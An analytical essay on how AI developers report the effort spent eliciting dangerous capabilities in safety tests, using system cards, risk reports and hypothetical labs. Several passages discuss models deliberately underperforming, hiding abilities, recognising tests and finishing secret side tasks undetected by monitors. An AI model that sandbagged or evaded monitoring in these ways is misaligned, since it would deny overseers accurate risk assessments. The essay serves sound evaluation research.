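Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) is more than 200 pages long. The two names refer to one model with different safeguards. Fable is open to everyone and blocks some requests about biology and hacking, while Anthropic offers Mythos to vetted people and organisations.

The card says early on that results come from the final versions of the model unless it states otherwise, and each section names the version that Anthropic tested. The card also defines "helpful-only" as a version without any safeguards. This is an improvement on Anthropic's reports for Claude 3 and 3.5, which mentioned a "low-refusal" version without defining it.

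The definitions are still somewhat confusing. The card's introduction describes both Mythos 5.1 and the helpful-only version as having no safeguards. But its summary says Mythos has "more permissive safeguards" and refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as recent Claude models. A low score from Mythos could therefore be partly due to refusals, and readers would need a count of them to interpret it.

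One test in the card did use the helpful-only version. It measured whether the model could run an online influence campaign, and the score fell in the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared to have reached its maximum and the targets were simulated people. Both doubts are reasonable, and more elicitation would not resolve either.

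The card also states that Anthropic generally took its figures for other companies' models from those companies' published results or from public leaderboards, and ran the tests itself only in some cases. A chart comparing Claude with a rival model may therefore reflect differences in elicitation as much as differences between the models. The effect of elicitation can be large, as the conflicting published scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500 showed. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this practice, which many readers of such charts probably don't expect.

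#### Participants' hours and engineers' hours

Ten weeks later, Anthropic replaced both models. Its launch page, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), reports that the new model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Elapsed time is an incomplete measure of effort, even for a success. A thousand agents working in parallel for 30 hours would use far more computing power than one agent, and the amount of human guidance could differ just as much.

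*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card's account of a biological risk exercise in which people worked with Mythos 5.2. One scenario was about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other about rare-earth metals. Each had 16 participants with a limit of 16 hours, for a maximum of 256 person-hours per scenario. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 in the rare-earth scenario thought they could not have finished in time without the model.

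Anthropic disclosed the number of participants in the test and their time limit. It also partly disclosed their expertise by stating that a team of phage experts wrote the best report. These details don't show how many hours Anthropic's own staff spent preparing the model for the participants.

The teams also reported "significant operational issues", which Anthropic attributes at least partly to its products and their tools and not necessarily to the model's abilities. METR would probably call many of these spurious failures. If a team lost four of its 16 hours to a broken tool, it might have written a better report without the fault. This matters because no report in the exercise to date has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and such low scores help support a judgement that the model falls short of a threshold.

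Other failures looked more like limits of the model itself. The model cited loosely relevant papers and overestimated the originality of small variations on existing work. A reader would want to know how much of the shortfall each kind of failure caused, because better tools would fix only the operational problems.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its higher threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agrees, but he wants to know what number would have changed the decision. Reed and colleagues looked for this kind of falsification condition in the 2025 reports and didn't find it. They noted that Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark, which is helpful, but didn't explain how the separate results would combine into a different verdict. Without that explanation, readers can't work out how much under-elicitation it would take to change the verdict.

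#### Claims that a model lacks a hidden ability

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) begins its argument about misalignment with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing. The first limitation it lists is that these capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes. Another is that the models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks.

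Hours of elicitation are weaker evidence for a claim about covert abilities than for one about hacking or biology. A model that hides its abilities could score low as easily after two months of work by Birch's team as after an afternoon at Alder, so a report would also have to describe how testers looked for deliberate underperformance. Anthropic's September card discusses possible sandbagging in dangerous capability tests and reports that its monitoring found no instances. It also rates Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at finishing secret side tasks undetected. Anthropic treats these results as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, and they make a clean monitoring record a little less reassuring.

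Outside review can change such reports after publication. In May, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger of AI automating research and development. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the updated review anticipated, and promised a further review if the changes affected its opinion. An appendix lists the differences between the two versions. Developers could also list what changed when they correct an elicitation claim, for example after a user finds a scaffold that doubles the score.

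### Guidance on a different kind of test

In November 2026, Anthropic also published *Building strong safety evaluations*, which advises people who build safety tests on how to design, run and report them. It warns that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. But it covers tests of a model's propensity to cause harm, meaning what the model tends to do when someone makes a request. It explicitly distinguishes these from tests of specific capabilities, so its definition leaves out the tests for which elicitation effort matters most directly.

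Effort still matters for propensity tests, but in a different form. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in a thousand. A team that writes 50 test requests has a 95 percent chance of seeing no dangerous answers, while a team that writes 3,000 has a 5 percent chance. Both teams might truthfully report that the model behaved well. For these tests, readers would learn more from the number and variety of requests than from the scaffold or the token limit.

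Anthropic explains that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model did better on a particular set of tests. The comparison is fair only if testers searched equally hard for weaknesses in both models. If they spent months collecting requests that the old model handled badly and then ran the same list on the new one, the new model could look safer only because nobody had looked for its own weaknesses.

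### How much a missing item proves

Reed and colleagues accept that reasonable readers could reach different grades with the same rubric. They graded three reports published within eleven weeks, covering one area of risk and one kind of test, and warn that these may not represent the industry or even the companies concerned. Their overall impression is that reporting has become more detailed over time.

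The reports also change faster than the studies of them. Reed and colleagues published their grades in October 2025, more than three months after the latest of the three reports. In autumn 2026, Anthropic released two generations of its strongest models within ten weeks. The tests have changed too. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, prompting them as a user would. One paragraph could describe the whole configuration of such a test, but it would leave out most of what affects the score of an agent with tools, a scaffold and a budget of millions of tokens.

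An item missing from a public report may also exist in a private one. Anthropic withholds some safety information as commercially sensitive, and gives compute as an example. This probably means the company's overall computing power more than the tokens used in a particular test, but a cautious lawyer might treat both as sensitive. Anthropic is working with METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as outside evaluators, and any of them may have seen unpublished details. Developers that signed the EU Code also send the AI Office a fuller report than the one they publish.

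If a report gives no figure for person-hours, that is only weak evidence that the developer did little elicitation. Suppose ten developers spent months on elicitation and ten spent a week, and that seven of the first group and nine of the second leave their hours out of their reports. Nine of the sixteen reports without a figure then come from developers who spent a week, so a missing figure raises the probability that the developer did little elicitation from 50 percent to about 56 percent.

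A missing figure for elicitation hours would be far more informative if developers normally published one. If only one in ten thorough developers left it out, and nine in ten of the others still did, there would be a 90 percent chance that a developer with no published figure had done little elicitation. Developers that had done little would then gain much less by omitting the figure.

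## Which disclosures make effort comparable, and which are missing

Each of the main proposals asks for only some of what a reader needs to judge elicitation effort. In the table, "required" means that a document asks testers to record or report the item, even if following the document is voluntary. "Suggested" covers weaker requests, such as when a document mentions the item only as an example, asks for only part of it, or sets a rule for testers without asking them to report on it. "Access" means the version of the model that testers had, its safeguards, and the terms on which they could use it. The table includes *Audit Cards* (2025), a format for documenting audits of AI systems, because it asks about the auditors' expertise and background.

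| Proposal | Methods | Ceilings | Search compute | Configurations tried | Tuning split | Person-time | Expertise | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues | Required | Required | Absent | Absent | Absent | Suggested | Absent | Required |
| METR guidelines and protocol | Suggested | Suggested | Absent | Absent | Suggested | Absent | Absent | Suggested |
| AISI | Required | Suggested | Absent | Suggested | Suggested | Absent | Absent | Absent |
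| NIST draft | Required | Suggested | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| International Network | Required | Suggested | Suggested | Required | Required | Absent | Absent | Required |
| EU Code | Required | Absent | Suggested | Absent | Absent | Suggested | Suggested | Required |
| Frontier Model Forum | Suggested | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Suggested | Suggested | Suggested |
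| *Show Your Work* checklist | Required | Absent | Required | Required | Suggested | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Evaluation Cards, by Reuel and colleagues | Suggested | Suggested | Absent | Absent | Suggested | Absent | Absent | Suggested |
| *Audit Cards* | Suggested | Absent | Suggested | Absent | Absent | Absent | Required | Suggested |
| AI Evaluator Forum letter | Required | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Required |

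Some of these marks are judgement calls. STREAM requires ceilings only for full credit. NIST's summary and the public comments on its draft mention none of the items marked absent in that row. The international network does not ask for total search compute, but it wants testers to label each run's log by purpose, and its glossary lists timestamps and token counts as log metadata, so a reader with the logs could add up the tokens.

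No proposal requires disclosure of person-time. A developer that followed both the network's guidance and the EU Code would cover at least part of every column, which no single document does. Even then, most of the information might never become public.

### The argument for publishing effort

The case for disclosure goes roughly like this. If two developers publish how much elicitation they did, a reader can judge whether their scores are about equally close to what each model can do. The reader can then compare the models, and the safety claims that depend on the scores. For this to work, four things have to be true:

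1. The developers count the same kind of work.
2. They count all of it.
3. Equal effort brings out a similar share of each model's ability.
4. The final score comes from tasks that the testers didn't use for tuning.

#### Counting the same kind of work

Suppose Alder has three AI agents testing scaffolds. One works from 9:00 to 11:00, another from 10:00 to 12:00, and the last from 14:00 to 15:00. Their individual times add up to five hours, but agents were at work for only four hours of the day. *Can It Actually Work?* (2026), a study of AI agents that design mechanical devices, counts overlapping activity once, which would give four hours here, and publishes this rule. The study also defines an attempt as building, testing and revising one type of device within three hours of active time, so an agent's internal retries don't count as further attempts. A developer that counted every retry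 could report thirty attempts for the same work.

Cost is also an unreliable measure of effort, because it depends on discounts. *La Agente Óptima* (2026), a study of AI agents for automated laboratories, reports the bill for one session that used 13.1 million input tokens. The provider charged less for 12.1 million of them because it had already processed them earlier in the session. The main model's share of the bill was $12.80, but it would have been $67.30 without the discount. Two developers could therefore do identical work and report costs that differ by a factor of about five.

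*What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a review of studies that add tools or skills to AI agents, states that researchers can claim two agents had exactly equal budgets only if they fixed a common cap in advance, along with rules for how each agent may spend it. Rival developers have no common cap, so their published totals can support only a rough comparison. That may be enough for a reader who wants to distinguish an afternoon of work from two months of it.

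None of the proposals contains a shared counting rule. Until one does, a developer can at least publish its own rule next to its total. A reader can then see why Alder's "five agent-hours, overlaps counted twice" differs from Birch's "four hours, overlaps counted once."

#### Counting all of it

A total can follow a clear rule and still leave out most of the work. *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026) deals with a case where the work is unusually easy to count. A language model writes scaffolds, software tests each one, and the results guide the next round. The paper counts cells, each of which is one scaffold run on one task. It includes cells from both the search and the final selection, when researchers retest the candidates to decide which scaffold to keep.

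If Birch's software tries 60 scaffolds on 100 tasks, the search takes 6,000 cells. Running the best five scaffolds ten more times on every task to select among them would take another 5,000. A report that covered only the search would omit nearly half the testing. Even a count of all 11,000 cells would leave out the tokens the language model used to write the scaffolds and any time people spent reading the results.

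Labelled logs like those the international network recommends would fill most of these gaps, as long as testers log everything. They wouldn't cover work done before the project began, such as building a borrowed scaffold.

#### Equal effort on different models

The same month of work can bring out nearly all of one model's ability and much less of another's. On CORE-Bench Hard, for example, switching to Claude Code helped Opus 4.5 and hurt Opus 4.1. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* suggests some reasons why fine-tuning might fall short. A model might do a task better with an inhuman strategy than by imitating human demonstrations, or it might need more examples than the testers have. Two teams that spent equal time training their models on human demonstrations could therefore bring out very different shares of their models' abilities.

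A reader needs to know how good a team's procedure is at finding an ability that is really there. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives a way to express this. Let q₁ be the chance that the procedure brings out the harmful behaviour if the model is capable of it, and q₀ the chance that it appears to do so if the model is not. If the reader's initial probability that the model has the ability is p, the probability after the testers fail to find it is

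p(1 − q₁) / [p(1 − q₁) + (1 − p)(1 − q₀)]

Suppose the probability that the model has the ability, p, is 50 percent before testing, and the probability of a false positive, q₀, is 5 percent. If Birch's procedure finds the ability 80 percent of the time when it exists, failing to find it lowers the probability to about 17 percent. If Alder's finds it only 30 percent of the time, the probability falls only to about 42 percent, so the reader learns very little. Readers can't tell from the hours spent which case applies, although more hours will usually raise q₁, the probability of finding an ability that exists.

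Estimating q₁ requires a positive control, a model already known to have the ability. METR's check on a reference model serves a similar purpose. METR also suggests, but does not strictly require, trying the procedure on a "password-locked" model, which developers train to act less capable unless it sees a particular password. If the procedure works, the model should score the same with or without the password. However, there may be no earlier model known to have the most dangerous abilities, and a procedure that works on a locked model may fail on one that performs poorly for other reasons.

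#### Keeping the test separate

The proposals already contain an adequate field for only this premise, which is the international network's rule that testers keep a separate evaluation set and document how they divided the items.

Reporting how many times the testers ran the final test would also help. Readers could find this number in the network's labelled logs, but only if they have access to them.

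### Alder and Birch in three weeks and eight

The following case shows what each field adds. Alder and Birch each test a model on the usual 100 hacking tasks, and both have promised stricter safeguards if it scores 50 percent. Alder has four engineers and scores the model once a week for three weeks. Birch has two specialists and scores it after every twenty configurations. We assume for now that both tune on 100 separate practice tasks, and that the final score on the real test matches the last practice score.

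| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Final score | 40% | 46% |
| Person-hours | 480 | 640 |
| Configurations tried | 3 | 60 |
| Scores during the work | 32%, 39%, 40% | 30%, 38%, 46% |
| Hours in the last round | 160 | About 213 |
| Gain in the last round | 1 point | 8 points |

From the first two rows alone, a reader would conclude that the companies made similar efforts. Both seem to have tried hard, and neither has reached 50 percent. Birch's low score might even look slightly better supported, because Birch worked a third longer.

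The intermediate scores change that comparison. Alder's model gained seven points in the second week and one in the third, so its gains seem to be levelling off. Birch's model gained eight points in each of its last two rounds, with no sign of slowing. Another such round would take it to 54 percent, past the threshold. Birch's 46 percent is probably the worse underestimate, even though Birch spent more hours and tried twenty times as many configurations.

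These curves support only limited conclusions. With 100 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 5 points. Birch's total rise of 16 points is about 2.4 standard errors of the difference, which is unlikely to be chance alone, but a single rise of 8 points is only about 1.2. Alder's flat week could also mean that its engineers ran out of ideas. They tried only three configurations, and a fourth with a new tool might have added ten points. On this evidence, neither company has shown that its model is safely below 50 percent, because Alder tried too little variety and Birch stopped while its scores were still rising.

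Suppose that Birch had no practice tasks and compared all sixty configurations on the 100 tasks that supplied its final score. Some of the rise from 30 to 46 percent would come from luck and from fitting prompts to those tasks. Configuration 60 might score 39 percent on new tasks, which would make Birch's model look no stronger than Alder's. The reader would also have been wrong to think that the score was still climbing. Overestimating the score is a cautious mistake for Birch's own safety claim, because it makes the model look closer to the threshold than it is, but it does much more damage to a comparison of the two models.

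Suppose instead that Birch tuned properly, and that Alder started with a scaffold its product team had developed over 3,000 hours. Alder's three scores, starting at 32 percent, would then be the last part of a much longer curve, and a gain of one point after 3,480 hours would be fairly good evidence of a limit. Alder would have put in over five times as many hours as Birch while reporting fewer. But a scaffold built for office work might not suit hacking, so the reader would also want to know what the product team had built it for.

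### Six fields that the proposals lack

The case depended on some information that developers have no clear duty to report. The table lists the six most important gaps and the closest existing request for each.

| Missing field | Closest existing request |
|---|---|
| A shared rule for what counts as elicitation | The Frontier Model Forum suggests publishing hours but doesn't define them |
| Why the testers stopped | METR sets conditions for stopping but doesn't ask testers to report which one they met |
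| The gain from the last round | The international network asks for the effect of each change, so a reader of the log could work it out |
| Inherited work | STREAM lets a developer simply name a public scaffold |
| Elicitation by AI agents | The network allows automated searches for prompts and applies its ordinary logging rule to them |
| The effort expected of a real adversary | The EU Code requires developers to match likely misusers, but puts figures on attackers only for model theft |

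The score gain from the last round of elicitation is the easiest missing disclosure to add, since any team that keeps a log already has the number. *Show Your Work* recommends reporting a similar measure, the expected score as a function of the number of tries, but that curve doesn't suit a manual search.

A report can state in one sentence why elicitation stopped. The same score should be read very differently if the reason is "No configuration has beaten the best one in three weeks" than if it is "the model was due for release on Friday." Pre-registering a stopping rule would make the stated reason more credible. The glossary of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls pre-registration best practice but doesn't mention stopping rules.

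Inherited work is harder to report because nobody may know how much there was. A public scaffold, for example, can contain contributions from hundreds of people. The Frontier Model Forum allows lighter elicitation for small upgrades, which widens this reporting gap because the new score then rests partly on the earlier work. Developers who do this should report the earlier effort along with the new effort. If the hours are unknown, listing the name, version and original purpose of each borrowed component would still help.

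#### When AI agents do the elicitation

A developer that uses AI to search for scaffolds or prompts may report a few human hours and thousands of configurations. Neither number is comparable to the same number from a team of engineers. *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* highlights another choice, how to divide testing among the candidates. Each result affects what the search tries next, so the division changes which scaffolds it produces.

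Suppose Birch can run 6,000 cells. It could test 60 scaffolds on 100 tasks each, or 600 scaffolds on 10 tasks each. At a true success rate of 50 percent, a score on 10 tasks has a standard error of about 16 points, so the scaffold with the best score will often be a lucky one, and the search would then favor similar scaffolds. To judge an automated search, a reader needs to know how many candidates it tested, how many tasks and runs each one got, and which model wrote them. The model matters because a stronger one may write better scaffolds, and because an outsider with access to the same model could easily repeat the search.

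Reports should also state human and agent time separately. If Alder's engineer supervises fifty agents for six hours, "six human hours and 300 agent-hours" is clearer than "306 hours of elicitation."

#### How hard an attacker would try

Effort is only large or small relative to what someone else would do. AISI uses elicitation to estimate what different attackers could achieve, but it doesn't publish a standard amount of effort for each type of attacker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded companies' safety policies partly on whether their elicitation would match potential attackers' efforts. One framework earned 75 percent on this criterion. It promised to consider the relevant attackers' resources and listed techniques such as fine-tuning and multi-agent setups. The graders wanted more detail on those resources, such as the computing power used for fine-tuning.

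With a figure, the comparison is simple arithmetic. If the ten model thieves in the EU Code's security rules spent three months on elicitation, or about 5,200 hours, that would be about eight times Birch's 640 hours. Birch could argue that no such group will get hold of its model, or that the score would stop rising long before 5,200 hours. Both arguments are reasonable, but Birch would have to make them, and its rising curve would be evidence against the second.

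### Adequacy as an assumption to defend

Effort figures can't show whether a developer did enough to elicit a model's capabilities. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose that developers be required to state and defend the assumption that their elicitation was adequate. They list it among several assumptions that a safety case based on testing depends on. Others are that the developer has considered every relevant threat, and that a model which fails the test tasks would also fail at the real harmful task. They want regulation to require developers to publish the list with a justification for each assumption, as far as publishing is safe, and to have outside experts review it. Under their proposal, a developer would not be allowed to continue if the experts found the justifications inadequate.

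How much elicitation effort is adequate depends on the threat. If the concern is misuse by people, testers have to do at least as well as attackers would. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify this if testers have an advantage, such as being able to fine-tune a version without safety training while the public gets only monitored access. If the concern is a model acting on its own, testers can't use a human attacker as the benchmark and would have to get close to the model's true limit. They could fall short because they don't know about a technique or because the model deliberately does badly. Barnett and Thiergart say it's currently unclear how anyone could justify assuming that testers had come close to the limit.

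A developer can complete any list of fields, including the table that opens this section's comparison, without claiming that its elicitation was sufficient. *Declare and Justify* would require Birch to write something like "we assume that a likely attacker could not raise this score to 50 percent" and then defend it, which Birch's own figures would make difficult. The fields are still necessary, because an expert who reads only "we believe our elicitation was adequate" has nothing to review.

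The proposed consequence is harder to accept as a practical rule. Barnett and Thiergart concede that many of the assumptions cannot currently be well justified, so a strict regulator would probably have to stop a lot of development at once. They would consider that correct if the assumptions really are unsupported. A regulator that disagreed could still require the declaration and expert review but attach a milder consequence, such as a larger safety margin or an early retest. That would reduce the pressure to do the work properly, but people could still see and challenge the assumptions.

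### A minimal set of fields

The disclosures below are this report's own inference from the gaps above, and no published proposal contains all of them. The list is meant to be short enough for a developer to fill in for every test that supports a claim of low ability. The right-hand column shows what Birch might write.

| Field | Birch's entry |
|---|---|
| Person-time, whose it was, and the counting rule | 640 hours over eight weeks by one penetration tester and one scaffold engineer; excludes meetings |
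| Size of the search | 60 configurations, all designed by staff; 5.4 billion tokens |
| Scores during the work | 30%, 38% and 46% after 20, 40 and 60 configurations, on 100 practice tasks |
| Reason for stopping | Release date |
| Separation of tuning and test | 100 practice tasks for tuning; 100 other tasks, run once, for the final score |
| Inherited work | A public scaffold, named with its version; no earlier work on hacking |
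| Control | 48% on a named public model with the same procedure |
| Assumed adversary | Ten professionals for three months, about 5,200 hours |

These entries would supplement the methods, ceilings and access conditions, which STREAM already covers reasonably well. None of the entries reveals a jailbreak, a prompt or the design of a scaffold. An outside reviewer could check them against the full log and attest that they match.

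The scores during the work and the reason for stopping are the two most useful fields, and probably the two easiest to provide. Together they help a reader consider whether more effort would have changed the result, for which hours were only a proxy. The control is the next most useful, because it is the only field that distinguishes a weak model from a weak team. It also takes the most work, since the testers have to repeat some of their testing on another model. A developer might reasonably skip it for a minor update, consistent with Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's view that disclosure should be proportionate to the system's risk.

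The set lacks a shared rule for counting effort because one company can't create it alone, but a group called Evals-Consensus might be able to. According to the *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), a newsletter, the group has published its first consensus guidance on how to construct, document and report evaluations, after a public consultation and a Delphi process. In a Delphi process, experts answer several rounds of questions and see one another's views between rounds. This process is well suited to deciding whether to count meetings, failed runs or product work.

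### If hours become a target

If companies know that readers compare hours, they may add hours just to raise the total. A team could keep agents running over a weekend to add a few thousand configurations. The second draft of the EU Code would have made this worse by requiring developers to reach a set percentage of engineering hours. Developers already behave this way with test scores. The June digest describes a paper on companies that tune their models to public leaderboards at the expense of more general ability. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada warns that overly rigid reporting standards risk encouraging gaming.

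Developers gain less from padding their effort total when they publish several fields together. Padding can even hurt them, because a large total next to a steadily rising curve draws attention to unfinished work.

The curve is also open to abuse in a way that is harder to spot. Birch could find its best configuration in week five, then spend three weeks on trivial wording changes so that the last round shows no gain. A reader of the summary would take the flat line to mean that performance had reached its limit. The full log would show that the last twenty configurations were all rewordings, which is one reason to have a reviewer read it.

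The paper in the digest proposes that leaderboards use private tests and choose among them at random, so that companies gain more from improving their models broadly than from preparing for one test. The same approach might work for dangerous capability tests. After a developer publishes its report, an outside team could pick one of the tests at random, spend two weeks on elicitation, and publish how much the score changed. METR already recommends that another team try to improve on a result. If developers didn't know which test the team would choose, the easiest way to avoid embarrassment would be to do the elicitation properly on all of them. The outside team would need the same model access as the developer's own testers, including access to the version without safeguards, which few outside evaluators have today.
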